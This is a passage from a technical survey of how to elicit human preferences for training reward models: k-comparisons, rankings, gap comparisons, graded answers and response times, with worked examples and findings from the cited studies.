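Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that k-comparisons become harder for people as k grows. Their guarantees allow for mistakes, but Rob-Comptron's number of questions stays on the order of n log k, ignoring other logarithmic factors, only if the error rate η stays below some fixed level under 50%, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models how people choose between two options with several features. For the same difference in value, the choice is easier when the options are more similar, because people can ignore the features the options share and have fewer trade-offs to make. If we treat each context as a feature, two sets of decisions that differ in 64 contexts should be harder to compare than two sets that differ in two. In the model, this difficulty makes choices between two options noisier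 but does not bias them, so repeating the comparison would still help.

A larger k might require much more repetition. Suppose the judge perceives the speed bump's fraction with a new Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1 each time she answers. If the true fraction is in the middle of Comptron's final interval, it is 1/k away from the boundary that the last question tests. For k = 8, the distance is 0.125 and she answers wrongly 11% of the time. For k = 64, it is 0.016 and she answers wrongly 44% of the time, so the learner needs about 40 times as many repetitions of that question as for k = 8.

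In this model, the number of repetitions eventually grows as k², so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. Without repetition, increasing k would hardly improve the estimates once 2/k is smaller than the judge's own error of 0.1, so small values of k would provide most of the benefit.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Research on reward models has tried a related kind of comparison, in which the two responses being judged answer different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with two datasets, six base models and three ways of training the reward model. These comparisons led to substantially better reward models than comparisons of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were very similar, and it shrank as they became more varied.

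Such a question can give some information about gaps. If the best response to prompt 1 ranks above the best response to prompt 2, and the worst response to prompt 1 ranks below the worst response to prompt 2, then the gap between best and worst is larger for prompt 1. But if prompt 1's best and worst responses each rank above their counterparts for prompt 2, the order doesn't show which gap is larger.

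A more basic difficulty is that the answer depends on the zero point of each prompt's utility. A developer can know exactly which models she prefers without knowing whether a perfect response to a trivial question is better than a mediocre response to a hard one, because her preferences over models leave the zero points arbitrary. The zero points cancel in a k-comparison.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that people can compare responses to different prompts if their judgments come from a single reward function that gives every prompt-response pair a comparable value. It also warns that the function may change abruptly from one prompt to another, so learning about one prompt may not help with the next. The experiments in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* can't show whether people have such a function, because another reward model supplied all the labels. A reward model always computes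 a number for each response, so it can compare any two.

### Have people answered such questions?

Bhatia and colleagues' results are theoretical, and no one appears to have tested Comptron on people. The closest evidence from language models is Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, in which labellers said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on three prompts, so the labellers were in effect answering a 3-comparison. The payment-based method succeeded in that experiment, which is consistent with additive utilities, but the labellers had just stated what each improvement was worth to them and may have added up the amounts.

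In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested much larger questions by asking ten people to choose between two classifiers that predict whether a patient has cancer. For each classifier, a chart showed how many patients out of 100 it would diagnose correctly, how many cancers it would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. Each choice is like a 100-comparison in summary form, which simplifies by treating all missed cancers as equally bad and all false alarms as equally bad.

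The only unknown is then the weight of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm. Each weight corresponds to a best threshold for diagnosing cancer, so Ali and colleagues could find a person's weight by searching for the threshold that person liked most. Each round of four comparisons halved the search range, so five rounds narrowed it to about 3% of its original width.

The results implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. For three of the ten, it was about six times as bad. Ali and colleagues then asked each person to make 15 further comparisons between random pairs of classifiers. The fitted weights predicted 73% of one person's choices and at least 87% of everyone else's.

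These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues note that they had no baseline, and if many of the random pairs were easy, a rough guess at the weights might have predicted the choices almost as well. The participants were also aged 25 to 28 and highly educated. The interviews are better evidence for this kind of question. All the participants knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, and they agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than giving a number.

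The participants found it harder to predict results from the charts, and said that descriptions of the financial or emotional consequences of each mistake would have helped. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) gives a fuller account of a ten-person study and reports that the answers about similar classifiers supported its assumptions about noise. Similar classifiers are close to tied, so a wrong answer about them harms the learner least.

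*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to measures other than weighted sums. These measures could represent some of the fairness priorities that Flanigan and Si describe, such as a penalty for unequal error rates between groups. But the paper's preliminary study, also with ten people, fitted only weighted sums, so it doesn't show whether people can express such priorities by comparing classifiers.

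The medical study suggests a way to make k-comparisons more practical. Comptron searches for a separate gap in every sampled context, but a developer could sort the contexts into a few kinds of mistake and treat all mistakes of one kind as equally bad. With five kinds and k = 64, Comptron would need only 29 error-free answers, and the questions could show counts instead of listing 64 contexts. The estimates would then depend on how well the contexts were sorted. If one kind included both a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose, no answer about the whole group could distinguish how bad each mistake is.

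## Other questions that carry more than a pairwise choice

A k-comparison gives the learner more information than a pairwise comparison because it covers several contexts at once. Researchers have also tried offering more options within one context, asking for a comparison of two differences, asking how strong a preference is, and timing the answer. The table shows which limitation of pairwise comparisons each of these could address.

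| What the learner receives | Additional information | Limitation it could address |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of K options in one context | More comparisons per option read | Learning takes many questions |
| Which of two utility gaps is larger | Relative size of the gaps | Mistakes in different contexts can't be weighed |
| A graded answer | Strength of preference, as the judge reports it | Slight and strong preferences count equally |
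| The response time | Strength of preference, inferred from speed | Slight and strong preferences count equally |

The amount of information in an answer is a poor guide to which question to ask. A pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out, while a ranking of nine options can provide up to log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits. But the ranking doesn't show whether a mistake in one context is worse than a mistake in another. A 2-comparison also provides at most one bit, and in the car example that was enough to choose the right rule.

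### Rankings of several options

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each from the options that remain. If option i has strength wᵢ, the ranking 1, 2, …, K has probability

w₁/(w₁ + … + w_K) · w₂/(w₂ + … + w_K) · … · w_(K−1)/(w_(K−1) + w_K).

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) describes the same model as a race. Each option i gets a random finishing time from an exponential distribution with mean 1/wᵢ, and the person lists the options in order of finishing time. Option i finishes before option j with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry win rate.

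The race also shows how the K(K − 1)/2 pairs in a ranking depend on each other. Each option has only one finishing time, so a weak option that happens to finish early wins nearly all its pairs at once.

To see how much a ranking is worth, suppose that m people each rank K of n items. Hajek and colleagues proved that for any unbiased method, the worst-case total squared error of the scores is at least

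(n − 1)²/(mK) · 1/(1 − H_K/K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The product mK is the total number of options people read. The second factor is 4 for pairs and about 1.5 for rankings of nine, and it approaches 1 as K grows. For the same amount of reading, longer rankings can therefore lower this bound by at most a factor of 4.

The formula also implies that when the scores are nearly equal, one ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) independent comparisons.

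| Options ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent comparisons | Options read in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 190 | 32.8 | 65.6 |

Ranking nine responses replaces 12 pairwise comparisons and requires reading nine texts instead of about 25. But in the worst case, sorting nine items takes at least 19 comparisons, even if every judgment is correct. Rankings therefore save the most effort when the options take a long time to read and little time to compare.

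For scores within a fixed range, Hajek and colleagues proved that people must read on the order of n options in total before any method can estimate the scores reliably. If the options are drawn at random, on the order of n log n are enough for maximum likelihood on the complete rankings. The same number is enough for methods that treat all the pairs in each ranking as independent, or that keep only K/2 pairs with no option in common from each ranking of K options. In simulations with 1,024 items, breaking full rankings into separate pairs raised the squared error about fourfold when all scores were equal, and about sixfold when they ranged from −2 to 2.

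The saving is larger if we count how many answers people give instead of how much they read. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, found that asking each person to rank K items reduces the required number of answers by about a factor of K. Their result also covers people with different tastes, as long as a few hidden features explain the differences.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is safe only if the ranking is complete. For incomplete rankings, *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that giving every available pair equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose coffee, tea and milk have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and people name only the drink they like least. Each answer gives two pairs, and the named drink loses both. Under the Plackett–Luce model, people name milk 51% of the time and coffee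 16%, so coffee wins 76% of its recorded pairs with milk, although its true win rate against milk is 71%.

Rankings don't help to weigh mistakes across contexts, even if they contain no errors. Suppose the car can also slow down. At the stop sign, the judge ranks braking first, slowing down second and driving on last, and at the postbox the judge gives the reverse order. If we multiply or divide all the utilities at the postbox by ten, both rankings stay the same. Adding more options to each ranking wouldn't change this, because an error-free ranking contains the same information as error-free comparisons of all its pairs.

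### Comparing two differences

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "distinguishability query" for reinforcement learning, where people usually compare two recordings of a robot's behaviour. The labeller instead sees two pairs of recordings, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better recording in that pair only. The query has four possible answers, so it can provide up to two bits.

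If the easier pair is the one with the larger utility gap, the answer also settles a 2-comparison. Suppose a is better than b in context x₁, and c is better than d in context x₂. The first gap is at least as large as the second if

u(x₁, a) − u(x₁, b) ≥ u(x₂, c) − u(x₂, d).

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(x₁, a) + u(x₂, d) ≥ u(x₁, b) + u(x₂, c).

This is a 2-comparison between the decisions (a, d) and (b, c). In the car example, (a, d) means braking at both the sign and the postbox, and (b, c) means driving on at both. Asking which gap is larger is therefore the same as asking which of these pairs is better.

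The learner can draw a conclusion about the harder pair even though the labeller doesn't say which of its options is better. If the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d, the inequality holds whichever of c and d is better, so one answer settles two 2-comparisons.

Comparing gaps can also give a cardinal scale if there are enough intermediate options. If the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, B's utility is halfway between A's and C's, and further comparisons can find the quarter points. With only two options per context, the learner can order the gaps but can't measure their ratios. The lower bound of Bhatia and colleagues then applies with k = 2, so no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below 0.1.

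All this assumes that a larger gap makes a pair easier to tell apart. A labeller would truthfully report that a pair with a glaring typo is easier to judge than one with a subtle mistake about a drug dose, and the learner would then give the typo more weight. Asking "In which pair would the worse answer do more harm?" avoids this problem, although the labeller still has to notice the wrong dose. This question may also be harder to answer, which would remove one advantage of the original question.

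*Comparing Comparisons* reports tests of its method on tasks in which robots learn to move or handle objects. The method learned faster than earlier ones, particularly in classical control problems, where the strength of preferences matters for choosing between uncertain outcomes. In such tasks a large difference in performance is often easy to see, so the ease of choosing is probably a better guide to the size of the difference than it is for written answers.

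### Graded answers

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, proved that discarding grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" can make a ranking more accurate. In their model, a graded answer is equivalent to two independent random draws. One determines which item wins, for instance with the Bradley–Terry probability, and the other determines the grade, from a distribution that is the same for every pair.

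Suppose item A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and grades run from 1 to 4 in each direction, as on the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude. Whichever item wins, 80% of answers have grade 1 and 20% have grade 4. The learner can rank the items by counting wins or by averaging the grades, counting them as negative when B wins.

| Method | Average lead of A per answer | Standard deviation per answer | Chance of ranking A first after 100 answers |
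|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | 0.20 | 0.98 | about 98% |
| Averaging grades | 0.32 | 1.97 | about 95% |

Using the grades makes A's average lead 1.6 times as large but doubles the noise, so the learner needs about 59% more graded answers to reach the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues show that, with four grades, this distribution makes the disadvantage of averaging as large as possible.

Their theorem covers any number of items, assuming that there are no ties and that the learner ranks items by their total wins or total grades. As the number of answers per pair grows, the error from counting wins becomes negligible compared with the error from averaging grades. With few answers, averaging grades can still do better. In simulations with two items, counting wins became more accurate only after a certain number of answers, and it needed more when the items were closer in quality.

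The most important condition is that the grade doesn't depend on the gap between the items. The grades then contain no information about which item is better, so discarding them unsurprisingly helps. To motivate the model, Xu and colleagues show that extreme results are rarer than moderate ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of answers. This doesn't show that the size of a result is unrelated to the gap, since mismatched basketball teams presumably produce more lopsided scores than evenly matched ones.

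Grades that do reflect the gap can correct a serious mistake. In the earlier example of pooled preferences, 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If slight preferences get grade 1 and strong ones grade 4, the average grade favours B by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, while a count of votes favours A. Whether to keep the grades therefore depends on whether people use them consistently and whether the goal is a ranking or a measure of how much each choice matters.

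### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this to estimate preference strength from response times, so people don't have to report it.

Response times can reveal which option is better even when the distribution of the noise is unknown. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) for this kind of inference. Each time a person compares A and B, she perceives some difference D between their utilities, and the average of D is the true difference. She chooses A if D is positive and B if it is negative, and she answers faster when D is further from zero.

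Win rates alone can't show whether this average is positive. If D is 0.1 on 60% of occasions and −1.0 on the other 40%, A wins more often but B is better on average. But suppose that for every time limit, she chooses A within the limit at least as often as she chooses B within it. Since quick answers correspond to large differences, P(D > z) must be at least P(D < −z) for every z above zero. The average of D is

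∫ [P(D > z) − P(D < −z)] dz, from z = 0 to infinity,

so it can't be negative. A is therefore at least as good as B, whatever the shape of the noise and however exactly time depends on D.

This test is sometimes inconclusive. In the example just given, B leads among the quick answers and A leads overall, so the condition holds for neither item. The learner then needs a more specific model.

The usual model is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the utility gap, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person decides when the evidence reaches b or −b. The chance of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b, and the average decision time is b·tanh(bv)/v.

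Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that with b = 1, these formulas give

utility gap = average choice / average decision time,

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. This helps most when one option nearly always wins. Gaps of 3 and 4 lead to win rates of 99.75% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart, but the average decision times are 0.33 and 0.25. According to their variance formulas, using response times reduces the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap of 1 by a factor of about 1.8. For a gap of 4, the factor is about 190.

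A learner often sees each pair only once, so it has to estimate the average response time from similar pairs. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss for which small errors in this estimate affect the learned reward only at second order. In simulations and in a partly simulated test with images, their method was more accurate than training on choices alone.

### Response times from people who disagree

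Sawarni and colleagues' formula assumes that everyone has the same reward function. Echenique and colleagues show how to find the average utility gap when people differ, even if each person answers anonymously and only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time and average the results. The weight is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones.

In the example of pooled preferences, 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1.0. With b = 10, A wins 53% of comparisons. The model predicts the following averages:

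| Group | Average choice (+1 for A) | Average time | Average weight | Average weighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who prefer A | 0.76 | 76 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 40% who prefer B | −1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The last column contains each group's true utility gap. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 1.00 = −0.34, which correctly puts B ahead. Counting votes would put A first, and so would dividing the whole population's average choice by its average time. In the same example, Aiyer and Shao's method needed eight answers from each person to put B ahead.

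The calculation requires the threshold b, which the learner can estimate from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, noise moves the evidence much further than the drift does, so the number of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimated average gap converges to the true one as the number of people grows. On simulated data and on real choices between smaller early payments and larger later ones, their method did about as well as one that was given the threshold. The error of the method that used only choices eventually stopped falling as it received more answers.

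*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds a similar benefit for a model that adapts to unfamiliar people from examples in its prompt. Choices alone do not always give the model enough information to adapt, but choices together with response times do if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

The basic model of Echenique and colleagues uses the same threshold b for everyone, just as the earlier theory used the same β. If some people are hasty, the learner will wrongly infer strong preferences from their speed and give those people too much influence.

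Reading time causes a further problem for language models. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to view two images as constant, but the time needed to read text may depend on its content. Suppose one unit of time in the model is ten seconds. Gaps of 4 and 40 then give decision times of 2.5 and 0.25 seconds. This difference would be hard to detect if reading two long answers took about a minute and varied by several seconds. Response times are therefore unlikely to show that a medical error is 1,000 times as bad as a spelling error.

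Echenique and colleagues report that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times. Recording them would take little work and no extra effort from labellers.

### What these questions demand of people

The questions that would teach a learner the most can be the hardest to answer. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which these models disagreed most. It reports that the two behaviours in such a pair often looked identical to people, so its experiments let them skip difficult questions.

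*DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching skills to robots, takes this difficulty into account. It draws the two behaviours from different policies instead of one, and it counts a pair as distinguishable only if a calculated value is above a threshold. A distinguishability query lets the labeller avoid the harder of two pairs but requires her to look at four recordings instead of two. Feng and colleagues still expect it to reduce the overall effort.

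Reporting the strength of a preference takes additional effort, as Sawarni and colleagues point out about numerical ratings and confidence scores. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers took only slightly longer to state a payment than to choose. The extra time is a small drawback if the payments measure the same preferences as the choices.

Economists have tested this with lotteries. They may ask someone to choose between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, or ask her what certain amount she would value as much as the lottery. If she answers $16, she should choose the lottery over the $14. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 747 experiments. In about 70–80% of them, more people chose the safer option than their stated values implied.

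Noise and differences between people can also create such a discrepancy, so it doesn't prove that the two methods measure different preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences, but this test could easily miss a real difference. When they matched choices and stated values from the same people and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious in their choices in roughly half the groups and in their stated values in the other half, so a developer couldn't correct for the difference by raising or lowering all the stated values.
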